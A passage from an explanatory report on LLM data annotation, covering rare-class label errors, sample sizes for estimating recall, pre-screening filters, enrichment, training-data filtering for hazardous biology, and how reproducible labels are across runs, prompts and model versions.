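Weighting missed cases heavily makes sense in a literature search because people read the articles the model keeps and remove the irrelevant ones. About 78% of the articles GPT-4o kept were irrelevant. In fully automated annotation nobody removes them, so they would all have the wrong label in the finished dataset.

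### Rare findings in test data

False alarms are especially harmful when LLM labels are used as the correct answers in a test of another system. A hospital might have an LLM label scans by reading their radiology reports, then use those labels to test software that looks for the same findings in the scans themselves. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a certain finding, and the LLM mislabels 1% of the scans with the finding and 1% of those without it. It marks 99 of the 100 scans that have the finding, but also 99 of the 9,900 that don't. A perfect detector would flag only 99 of those 198 marked scans, so it would appear to find half of the cases.

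A perfect detector's apparent recall therefore equals the precision of the labels, which can be calculated with the formula near the start of this section. At 10% prevalence, with labels that are 99% accurate in each class, apparent recall would be about 92%.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, using 10,000 cases and LLMs of varying quality. At 10% prevalence, a perfect detector appeared to have a recall of about 53% when the LLM wrongly marked 10% of the scans without the finding as positive. The paper's abstract links this figure to a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the formula gives an apparent recall of 69% at that rate.

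The researchers also simulated a detector with a true recall of 95%. At 10% prevalence, when the LLM's false-alarm rate was above 5%, the measured recall was below 95% in all 5,000 trials. Reducing the LLM's false alarms from 10% to zero narrowed the uncertainty about the detector's recall by up to 24 percentage points, compared with up to 6 points for the same reduction in misses. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore recommend prompts that avoid false alarms when labelling rare findings. Literature searches instead need prompts that avoid misses, so the right prompt depends on how the labels will be used as well as on the prevalence.

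Their simulated trials generate the detector's errors and the LLM's errors independently, but real errors may be related. For example, radiologists may describe faint findings in vaguer words, which would make an LLM more likely to miss them. If a detector finds 95% of 50 obvious cases and 40% of 50 faint ones, its true recall is 67.5%. If the labels include only the obvious cases, its measured recall will be 95%. False alarms by the LLM make a detector look worse than it is, but missed cases like these can make it look much better.

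Human reference labels have errors too. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, a study of Japanese medical texts, rechecked 200 reference cases and found that 8 needed correction, mostly for omissions or for marking slightly too much or too little text. A 4% error rate usually does little damage with common classes. But if a class makes up only 0.1% of the data, an expert who wrongly assigns one in every thousand other items to it creates about as many false cases as true ones.

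Experts may also disagree about what counts as a case. *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of LLMs that look for mistakes in real reports. Two radiologists checked 200 flagged reports. Both confirmed a mistake in 99 of them, and at least one did in 163, so the precision was 49.5% if both had to agree and 81.5% if one was enough.

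### How many items a check needs

Checking flagged items can measure precision, but recall also depends on the cases the labeller didn't flag. The simplest way to find those is to have people label a random sample of the whole dataset. If the prevalence of true cases is p, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.1% prevalence, a sample of 500 items contains none 61% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

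Estimating recall takes many more. To estimate a recall of about r with a margin of error of m, in 95% of samples, a project needs roughly this many true cases:

1.96² × r × (1 − r) / m²

Estimating a recall of 90% with a margin of 5 points requires 138 true cases. A random sample would need about 13,800 items to contain that many at 1% prevalence and 138,000 at 0.1%.

Crowd-labelling those samples would cost about $12,900 and $129,000 at the price quoted earlier, $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Labelling a million items with an LLM at $0.003 each would cost $3,000. Measuring the LLM's recall can therefore cost several times as much as the labelling. Targeted sampling, which looks for rare cases where they are most likely to occur, can reduce this cost.

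Checking a small sample of the unflagged items is much cheaper but leaves recall very uncertain. In the million-item example at 1% prevalence, the labeller leaves 971,200 items unflagged, of which 1,000 are missed cases. A random sample of 500 unflagged items would contain no missed case about 60% of the time. Finding none in 500 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.6%, or 5,800 missed cases, so we could conclude only that recall was probably above 61%. The same problem affects any check of the items that a pre-screening filter discards.

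Testing an improved prompt also takes many cases. Tai and Li give a rule of thumb for the easiest situation, in which the new wording corrects some errors and introduces none. If it corrects d items in a class, the improvement is about √d times its standard error. For a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, that ratio must be about 2.8, so d must be about 8. If the wording fixes an error that affects 8% of a class, the test needs about 8 / 0.08 = 100 items of that class. If the class makes up 1% of the data, a random sample would need about 10,000 items to include that many.

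### Ways to raise recall

LLMs sometimes overuse the rare label, as Claude Haiku did when it raised many false alarms on news comments. Researchers can often raise recall by asking for more inclusive labels, but this usually produces more false alarms.

Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed one test in which ChatGPT-4 rated the relevance of 448 articles, 148 of them relevant. Lowering the score needed for inclusion raised the number of relevant articles found from 113 to 128 and the number of irrelevant ones kept from 27 to 68. In another test they describe, a combination of two LLMs found 98% to 99% of the relevant articles, and 27% of the articles it kept were relevant.

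Some of the missed articles may not have mattered much. At the stricter threshold, ChatGPT-4 missed 51 articles across two reviews, but only six of these still counted as lost after the researchers screened the full texts.

For most reviews, finding 15 more relevant articles justifies keeping 41 extra irrelevant ones, but a third of the articles in that set were relevant. If recall and false-alarm rates were the same in a million items at 1% prevalence, the lower threshold would find about 1,000 more cases but add 135,000 false alarms, and precision would fall from 8% to 4%. An inclusive prompt is therefore much less useful for a rare class if nobody will check the items it flags.

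Better definitions can avoid this trade-off. When Tai and Li rewrote the definitions for the Pakistani reports, recall for "Other" rose, and precision rose too, from 0.44 to 0.54. The new definitions also raised F1 for "Other" by 0.05 in a different model, Gemma.

Some rewrites transfer less well between models. In a second task, on how politicians claim credit for European Union decisions, a definition written to fix Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 on the target class by 0.04 but lowered Llama's macro-F1 by 0.035. A project should therefore test new wording on the model that will label the data.

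This method needs some human labels, but a small number may be enough to find the problem. Tai and Li used 573 labelled reports to diagnose the errors, then read five to ten examples of each main kind. When they repeated the diagnosis on random subsets of 20 reports per type, "Other" was still the weakest class in 96% of the subsets.

A stronger model can also help. In the test by Post and colleagues, a small Llama model had a macro-F1 of 0.19 without examples, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5 mini. A trained person scored 0.76 on their first attempt. Both models remained weak on rare labels such as "Endeavor", which marks an action that ends without reaching its result.

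## Pre-screening: what a cheap first pass saves and loses

The calculations for rare cases assumed that an LLM labels every item. Many projects run a pre-screening filter first, and the main labeller reads only the items that pass.

Keyword filters keep or drop items according to the words in them. They cost almost nothing, and anyone can see why they dropped an item, but they miss cases that use other words. Li and colleagues began their search for elementary school texts with a vocabulary filter, which dropped a text if more than 5% of its words were ones people usually learn after age 12. Small classifiers take more of the text into account but need labelled examples for training, while a cheap LLM needs only a written question. Metadata filters use only information about an item, such as a video's title and description, so they also save the cost of downloading the items they drop.

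### What two stages cost and find

Suppose a filter costs f per item and keeps a share k of N items, and the main labeller costs c per item. The total cost is:

cost = N × f + N × k × c

Labelling everything would cost N × c, so the filter saves money if f is less than (1 − k) × c. A filter that keeps 10% of the items pays for itself as long as it costs less than 90% of the labeller's price. The share of true cases that survive both stages is:

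recall = filter's recall × labeller's recall on the cases it receives

The second factor can differ from the labeller's recall on the whole dataset. Suppose there are 100 cases, the labeller would find 80 of them if it read everything, and the filter keeps 90. Multiplying 80% by 90% gives an overall recall of 72%, but the cases a filter drops are often vague ones that the labeller would have missed anyway. If the labeller would have missed all 10 dropped cases, it finds 80 of the 90 it receives, and overall recall stays at 80%. If it would have found all 10, overall recall falls to 70%.

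A filter can also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of a million items at 1% prevalence, the labeller found 90% of the cases, wrongly flagged 2% of the ordinary items and had a precision of 31%. Suppose a filter first keeps 90% of the cases and 10% of the ordinary items, and the labeller's error rates stay the same. The labeller then finds 8,100 cases instead of 9,000, but raises 1,980 false alarms instead of 19,800, and precision rises to 80%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the ordinary items that pass a filter tend to look most like true cases.

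### Choosing videos by title and description

Mohammed and colleagues tested metadata filters for a dataset of videos of people interacting in emotional situations. They built search queries from lists of emotions, social settings and age groups, and took the first ten YouTube results for each query. Four people then read each video's title and description and voted on whether to keep it. Of 1,047 videos, 14.7% (about 154) got at least three votes to keep and counted as relevant.

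The researchers had four LLMs make the same judgement. The prompt described the task as a first-stage filter and told the models to keep a video when uncertain. Each model also reported its confidence, which the researchers converted into a score between 0 and 1 for keeping the video. A threshold of 0.5 reproduces the model's own decision, but for their main results they used the threshold that gave the best F1 on other search queries.

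| Model | Recall at 0.5 | Recall, tuned | Precision at 0.5 | Precision, tuned | F1 at 0.5 | F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.961 | 0.857 | 0.232 | 0.261 | 0.373 | 0.401 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.935 | 0.604 | 0.199 | 0.286 | 0.328 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.851 | 0.565 | 0.298 | 0.354 | 0.442 | 0.435 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.838 | 0.526 | 0.199 | 0.285 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

Tuning for F1 largely cancelled the instruction to keep uncertain videos. Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally kept about 720 videos, including 144 of the 154 relevant ones. After tuning, it kept about 325, including 93 relevant ones. At the study's rates of three minutes per video and $8 an hour, watching a video costs 40 cents, so tuning saved about $160 and lost 51 relevant videos, a saving of roughly $3 for each one lost. With Qwen, recall fell by 0.286 and F1 did not improve, because the best threshold differed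 between search queries.

The researchers argue that a filter should put recall first, so F1 was an odd choice of target. F1 weights precision and recall equally, although the next stage can remove irrelevant videos that the filter lets through but cannot recover relevant ones that it rejects.

They also tested two keyword filters. Filter A dropped videos whose metadata matched a list of unwanted types, such as music videos, and had a recall of 0.708. Filter B also required an emotional word such as "wedding" or "crying", and had a recall of 0.390. All four LLMs had higher recall than filter A at a threshold of 0.5, but only Gemma did after tuning.

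People also watched 298 of the videos. The table gives the cost of filtering and watching, apparently with the tuned thresholds. Dividing the total cost by the cost per relevant video gives the number of relevant videos found.

| Method | Total cost | Relevant videos found | Cost per relevant video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching everything | $119.20 | about 87 | $1.37 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $46.00 | about 63 | $0.73 |
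| Qwen3.6 | $48.00 | about 65 | $0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $54.28 | about 62 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | $47.47 | about 49 | $0.97 |
| Keyword filter A | $71.20 | about 63 | $1.13 |
| Keyword filter B | $27.60 | about 37 | $0.75 |

Gemma and keyword filter B cost almost the same per relevant video, but Gemma found 26 more. Those 26 cost an extra $18.40, or 71 cents each. Relevant videos were about twice as common here as in the full set, partly because two votes out of three were enough to count a video as relevant, so the cost per relevant video would probably be higher elsewhere.

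Whether the lost videos matter depends on what the dataset is for. YouTube has plenty more, so someone who wanted any 87 relevant videos could run Gemma on about 412 search results and pay $64 instead of $119. Generating artificial videos would cost about 85 cents each, if all of them were usable. A project that needs every case in a fixed collection cannot replace lost cases with other videos.

Metadata also limits how well any such filter can do. After watching the 298 videos, people changed their decision on 49, dropping 31 that had looked relevant and keeping 18 that had not. Those 18 were among the 87 relevant videos, so even a filter that exactly matched people's judgements of the titles and descriptions would have had a recall of only 79%.

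### The TikTok filter and its check

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* filtered its comments in two stages. Simple rules first cut 467,660 comments to 277,902 by removing duplicates, comments in other languages and comments without usable text. The largest group removed was 86,883 comments containing only emoji. Llama 3.3 70B then checked whether each remaining comment discussed immigration, migrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or related policies. It kept 25,974 and discarded 251,928.

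The LLM filter cost $6.14, or about 0.002 cents per comment. GPT-5.2 then labelled the comments it kept for $28, about 0.11 cents each. Labelling all 277,902 comments at that price would have cost about $300, so the filter saved about $265.

To find out what the filter had lost, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label 500 discarded comments from across the six parties' accounts. It found no reference to immigration in any of them, and so no hostility to immigrants. The researchers concluded that the filter was discarding irrelevant comments rather than hostile ones.

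A sample with no misses doesn't rule out misses in the remaining items. If a random sample of n items contains no cases, we can be 95% confident that the true share is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It follows from the chance of finding no cases in a random sample, given earlier as (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

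For 500 comments, that limit is 0.6%, so up to about 1,500 of the 251,928 discarded comments could be missed cases. GPT-5.2 marked 5,651 comments as hostile in the filtered pool, so the check alone shows only that the filter's recall is at least about 79% (5,651 / 7,163).

The actual recall may well be much higher, because the filter's question is almost the same as the first of the two questions in the labelling task. A comment that should fail the filter cannot count as hostile to immigrants, so the filter loses hostile comments only when Llama misclassifies them.

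Still, a model did the check, so it misses comments that both models misclassify, such as a hostile comment that refers to immigrants only by a coded nickname. The researchers acknowledge that having people label some of the discarded comments would make the check stronger.

The human test set doesn't fill this gap, because all 5,000 comments that people labelled came from the filtered pool. Hostile comments that the filter dropped were not in the test, so they could not lower any classifier's score. The classifiers' good results apply to comments that passed the filter. Someone who ran one of these classifiers on all TikTok comments would be using it mostly on a kind of text missing from both its training and its test.

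A stronger guarantee requires a larger sample. To be 95% confident that the filter's recall was at least 95%, the researchers would have had to check about 2,500 discarded comments and find no misses. At the study's price of 8.3 cents per human label, this would cost about $210, most of what the filter saved. Showing recall of at least 99% with the same confidence would take about 13,200 comments and $1,100, far more than the cost of labelling the whole collection with GPT-5.2.

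### Screening research articles

In systematic reviews, the first pass covers only titles and abstracts, and people then read the remaining articles in full. Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, asks for 99% recall before a tool replaces human screening. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, Sandner, Fontana and colleagues compared 14 approaches from papers found in June 2024 and concluded that none reached 99% consistently. Six reached about 95% or more and removed 48% to 79% of the records.

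A newer model came close to Cochrane's standard on medical questions with clear criteria. Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026), in *TiAb Review Plugin*, tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on 16,645 records from five searches about the treatment of sepsis and related conditions. They prompted the model to include a record when in doubt. It missed four of the 259 relevant records, an overall recall of 98.5%, and the screening cost about $23.

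Precision was only 2% to 15%, but 49% to 88% of the records in each search, about 10,500 in total, needed no human screening. At about a minute per record, that would save one person roughly 180 hours. If an LLM were doing the screening instead, at a tenth of a cent per record, skipping those records would save about $10.

Upgrading to a newer model could make this filter miss more relevant records. On a separate set of 1,993 records about animal studies of depression, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a recall of 96.1% and a precision of 53.4%. Four later versions, from 3.5 to 3.8, had recalls of 93.2%, 94.6%, 91.1% and 88.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most precise, at 72.2%, but missed 31 of the 280 relevant records, compared with 11 for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 raised its recall to 97.5% but cut its precision to 38.9%. A project that changes its model should therefore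 measure recall again and reset the threshold.

Recall was much lower in a review with less clear-cut criteria. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, screened 1,131 records for studies of what a person's gaze means to other people. Many studies track eye movements without considering their social meaning, and others examine that meaning without describing it in those terms. Seven LLM runs each found between 66% and 84% of the 316 eligible records. One experienced reviewer and a team of four assistants each found about 83%, no better than the best runs.

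Both models found fewer of the eligible records when they received all 1,131 records in one file than when they received about 100 at a time. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 82.6% to 66.8%, and Gemini 3's fell from 77.2% to 66.1%. The comparison can't show that file size alone caused the drops.

Keeping every record that either of two screeners selects raises recall, but the gain depends on how often they miss the same records. Each screener in the table below found about 83% of the eligible records on its own. If their misses were independent, any pair would find about 97%.

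| Pair of screeners | Eligible records found | Share of all records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and assistants | 98.1% | 57.2% |
| Reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 97.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 run twice | 87.3% | 48.5% |

Running GPT-5.4 a second time added little because both runs missed 40 of the same records. Pairing GPT-5.4 with a person worked almost as well as using two sets of human decisions.

All of these recall figures are probably too high. Figalová and colleagues looked for the full text of a record only if the reviewer, the assistants or either of two LLM runs had kept it. The other 209 records count as neither found nor missed. A later run kept 13 of those 209, and on a second look the researchers could not rule out two of the 13 from their abstracts. One person had also removed 4,160 records by title alone before the comparison began, and the researchers did not test how accurate that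 step was.

### Searching for rare cases instead of discarding common ones

An LLM's first pass can also find likely rare cases for people to label. This is called enrichment, because the resulting sample has a higher share of rare cases than the full collection. It addresses the problem, described in the previous section, that random samples contain too few rare cases to train or test a classifier.

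*Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025) used this method on Icelandic blog comments. GPT-4o mini rated about 800,000 comments for 25 tasks, such as detecting hate speech, sarcasm and sympathy, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. For each task, the researchers selected 1,200 comments for people to label: 600 that the model had rated 5, 500 that it had rated 1, and 100 chosen at random from the whole collection.

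The model gave the highest hate speech rating to 6,672 comments, about 0.8% of the total. A random sample of 1,200 would have included about ten of these. The enriched sample included 600, although people may not agree that all of them are hateful.

The method works less well if the model rarely recognises the class. GPT-4o mini gave its highest rating for surprise to only 27 comments. The selection also leaves out most comments rated 2, 3 or 4, which include the borderline cases. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding such comments in later work. Agreement between the model and people will probably be higher on this sample than on ordinary comments, because the sample consists mostly of cases the model rated as clear.

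An enriched sample can't directly show how common a class is. In the TikTok study, the researchers chose the 5,000 comments for human labelling so that GPT-5.2 had marked 40% of them as hostile with the one-question prompt. The 40% rate given earlier for that prompt therefore came from the sampling. GPT-5.2 marked 30.2% of the whole filtered pool as hostile with the same prompt. People confirmed only 49% of its hostile labels in the sample.

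Enrichment also loses cases, because people never see a hateful comment that the model rated 2. But the Icelandic project did not treat unselected comments as harmless. It also gave people the 500 lowest-rated comments for each task, so they could find cases that the model had completely missed.

### Removing hazardous text from training data

Some projects filter a dataset to remove the rare cases. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train language models that know little about the biology relevant to weapons. Here, a missed case is a hazardous document that stays in the training data, and a false alarm is a harmless document that the filter removes.

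Their filter had two stages:

1. Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents to make a blocklist. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 91.6% of the documents in the main training set contained too few and passed without further checks.
2. ModernBERT, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then review the other 8.4% and return the harmless ones to the training data.

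The classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training the language model. Running it on every document would have taken roughly ten times what it used, if the documents were of similar length.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main training set, they skipped the second-stage classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist caught. For a smaller set used at the end of training, they compared both methods. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, so the classifier classified nearly half of the documents caught by the blocklist as harmless.

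The recall formula applies here too, because a hazardous document with unusual vocabulary passes the blocklist and never reaches the classifier. But O'Brien and colleagues tested the filter without searching the kept documents for misses, by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data. The models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology, and their general abilities showed no decline. They also resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. They could still use such information when the prompt contained it.

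A project that uses labels to count or find cases has no equivalent test. The finished dataset looks the same even if the filter has dropped a third of the cases, so the project has to check for lost cases during filtering.

### Ways to limit the loss

Keeping uncertain items is the simplest safeguard. Labelling an item is worthwhile when p is greater than c / L, where p is the chance that the item is a true case, c is the price of labelling it and L is the loss from missing a true case. If a label costs 0.1 cents and a missed case costs $1, the filter should keep any item with more than a one in a thousand chance of being a true case. A threshold of 0.5 would make sense only if a missed case cost no more than two labels. An LLM's confidence score may not be an accurate probability, so it is safer to choose the threshold by measuring recall on known cases.

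Another option is to rank the items without discarding any in advance. The labeller starts with the most promising ones and continues until few relevant items seem to remain. Kataoka and colleagues ranked the sepsis records by Gemini's score. To find 95% of the relevant records, a reader would have had to read about 6% of all records in the easiest search and 49% in the hardest. Always keeping the top 20% would have meant reading more records than necessary in the easiest search and losing many relevant ones in the hardest.

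Reviewers who read documents in ranked order need a rule for when to stop. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tests a rule based on an estimate of how many relevant documents remain. Chao's estimator comes from research on animal populations, where the number of animals caught only once helps estimate how many were never caught. If several searches together find 40 relevant documents exactly once and 50 exactly twice, a simple version of the estimate is 40² / (2 × 50), or 16 documents not yet found. In simulations, a cautious rule that used the upper end of the estimate's margin of error reached about the same recall as earlier methods with less reading.

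Projects that do discard items can still send a random share of them to the labeller. For the TikTok comments, a random 2% of the discards would be about 5,000 comments and would cost $5.43 to label with GPT-5.2. Each case found would represent 50 in the discarded set, so ten cases would suggest about 500 losses. If the sample contained no cases, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 150 losses, and the lower limit on the filter's recall would be 97%, judged by GPT-5.2's own labels. The original check cost about $5 less but gave a lower limit of 79%. The sample would also provide discarded text for training and testing classifiers.

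People should label some of the discarded items too, because a model may share the filter's mistakes. Lawyers have long done this kind of check in large lawsuits. They use software to decide which documents to read, then read a sample of the rest to estimate "elusion", the share of unread documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

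A small margin of error for elusion can mean a large one for recall. Suppose a filter keeps 20,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000, and a sample of 2,399 discards contains 24 relevant ones, an elusion of 1%. The estimated loss is 9,000 relevant documents, which gives a recall of 69%. The margin for elusion is only about 0.4 percentage points, but the loss could be anywhere from about 5,400 to 12,600 documents, and recall from 61% to 79%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that people who sell or promote such methods have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately samples can measure recall. A project should therefore report the range for recall, along with how many discarded items were checked and who checked them.

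### What happens as labels get cheaper

Pre-screening saves less money as the main labeller's price falls. If GPT-5.2's price dropped to a tenth and the filter's stayed the same, labelling all the TikTok comments would cost about $30 and filtering first would cost about $9, so the saving would shrink from $265 to $21. If GPT-5.2's price fell to about a forty-fourth of its current level, the filter would save nothing. If both prices fell to a tenth, the saving would be only about $27.

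Cheaper labels reduce the money the filter saves, but not the number of comments it loses. If the filter had missed 1,500 comments, the most its check allows for, the current saving would be about 18 cents per lost comment. If labels cost a tenth as much, the saving would be 1.4 cents.

Filters will remain necessary for the largest collections. Li and colleagues estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu would cost $46 million, and at a hundredth of the price it would still cost $460,000. Filters also remain useful when people do the second stage, as in the video and literature studies, because human time doesn't get cheaper as models do. But labelling a few hundred thousand short texts already costs only a few hundred dollars, so projects where rare cases matter should usually label everything.

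## Reproducibility: whether the same labels can be obtained again

A project that labels every item avoids the losses of a filter, but its labels still come from one model, with one prompt, on one date. Another team may want the same labels a year later, to check a published result or extend the data. Their success depends on whether the answers stay the same when the model runs again, when the prompt is replaced by an equivalent one, and when the model is replaced by its next version. It also depends on whether anyone can still use the original model.

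### Running the same model twice

An LLM picks each token with probability proportional to exp(z / T), where z is the model's score for that token and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the answer. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% at a temperature of 1. Two runs will then disagree 48% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to 69% and the two runs disagree 43% of the time. At zero, the model always picks the more likely label, so two runs should always agree.

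A language model can give the same item different labels on different runs, even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and processors working in parallel don't always keep to one order. That difference can change the answer when two labels are almost tied. Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had 12 models screen 518 papers for two literature reviews, five times each, at temperature zero. Agreement between runs, measured with Gwet's AC2 (a statistic similar to kappa), ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B.

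Claude Haiku 5.5 gave nearly the same labels when Yue and Vance ran it again on 60,668 news comments in a later batch. It changed 2.4% of its toxicity flags, and kappa between the two runs was 0.93. The measured trend with reply depth changed by only 0.02 percentage points per level.

A change in 2.4% of the labels is small here because Haiku flagged about 22% of the comments. If it had flagged only 2% and 2.4% of all labels had still changed, half in each direction, the second run would have dropped 60% of the original flags and kappa would have been 0.39. A project looking for rare cases should report how many of its flagged items stay flagged in a second run, as well as agreement on all items.

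Hida and colleagues suggest accepting a label only if every run agrees, and having people label the other items. A fully automated project has no human labellers, so it can take a majority vote on those items or leave them unlabelled, which risks coverage bias.

### Asking the same question in other words

Rewording a prompt changes the model's input, and so the probabilities of the labels. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts that asked for the same thing, ten formal and ten conversational. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B used each prompt at temperature zero to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer expected, such as a number, a place or a person. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the meaning of the question and identify the answer type, and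 worst when asked what kind of answer someone would be expecting.

Majority voting across prompts made GPT-4o mini's labels more reproducible. Two single prompts gave the same label about 71% of the time, while two majority votes over ten prompts each agreed about 95% of the time. Some of that gain may come from shared prompts, because two groups of ten drawn at random from the same 20 prompts have five in common on average. Using ten prompts also cost ten times as much as using one.

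Liu's second task was to rate the truthfulness of 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale. The prompt's wording hardly changed the average closeness to the right answer, which ranged from 0.755 to 0.770 for GPT-4o mini, although only about 30% of the labels were exactly right. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency", meaning that a model keeps giving the same wrong answer however the question is worded. But the individual labels were less consistent than the averages, as pairs of prompts gave exactly the same label for only 46% to 71% of the statements.

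Other design choices also affect the results. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) changed the concept's definition, the context, the wording and the model in typical business research tasks, and the results shifted by 12 to 85 percentage points.

### LLM hacking

Different labels sometimes lead to a different conclusion, and Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong scientific conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether on purpose or by accident. The name comes from "p-hacking", which means trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result.

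In one study, researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including tweets, party manifestos and survey answers. Eighteen models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, labelled the texts at temperature zero with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another. One example was whether Conservative manifestos contained more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and again with the labels from every combination of model and prompt, which took about 1.4 million regressions.

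A conclusion counted as wrong if the LLM labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none (a false positive), showed none where the human labels did (a missed effect), or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction (a reversed effect). The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

risk = (false-positive rate + missed-effect rate + reversed-effect rate) / 2

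The first rate is calculated over the hypotheses for which the human labels show no difference, and the other two are calculated over the hypotheses for which they show one.

| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
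| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. The risk varied with the task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing. High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion, but it was still 16% in one task with a weighted F1 of 0.96. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by about 40% on average.

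Part of this risk comes from how researchers use significance tests. They treat a p-value of 0.049 as showing a difference and one of 0.051 as showing none, so a few changed labels can reverse the conclusion. False positives reached almost 70% where the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, but wrong conclusions were also common far from that threshold. The study may understate the risk, because it excluded texts on which the human annotators disagreed. However, all 18 models it tested are now old, and current ones may do better.

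Someone who wants a particular result has a much better chance of getting it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Some combination could also hide a real difference in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. These figures assume trying every combination, at least 90 per task. With only the seven best models, which a reviewer would probably accept without question, false positives were still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses and hidden differences for 68.1%.

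Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt type accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that their statistical model explained, and the model explained only 15% of the total variation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liu's results, because the two studies measured different things. Baumann and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples, and detailed prompts with short ones, after adjusting for accuracy. A better prompt works mainly by raising accuracy, so the adjustment removes most of its effect.

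One recommended safeguard is to register the model, prompt and settings before labelling, and to report the results of every combination tested. This makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but a combination registered in advance can still give a wrong one, because the 31% risk is an average over combinations not chosen for their results. Statistical corrections based on human labels can reduce false positives, but they also hide more real effects.

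### When a new version replaces the old one

Drift is a change in the labels that the same instructions produce, caused by a change in the model or its settings. Providers don't always announce these changes. Imran and Zaman note that a model can change while its API name stays the same, and that even a version number doesn't guarantee a fixed model.

Google retrained Perspective, its tool for scoring toxicity, without version numbers or a public list of changes. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number of toxic texts by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known toxicity test. A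 researcher who compared scores from different years could easily have mistaken the effect of the retraining for a real fall in toxicity.

Announced updates can change labels just as much. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had LLMs review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, using the official review form. On the same 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than with Opus 4.6, released in February. On 60 submissions, the share was 53 points lower with Gemini 4 Hydrogen than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running the same version twice on a sample of 24 papers changed the verdict on at most five of them.

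On that sample, the five Opus versions released during those months would have accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of the papers, in order of release. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't help, as Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

The ranking of the papers changed less than the verdicts. When Guo asked Opus 4.6 and 5.5 to place 57 other papers on a scale from worst to best, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The newer version mostly applied a stricter standard to a similar ranking. A project that saves scores as well as labels can partly correct for the stricter standard by choosing a new cut-off, but it needs human labels to do so.

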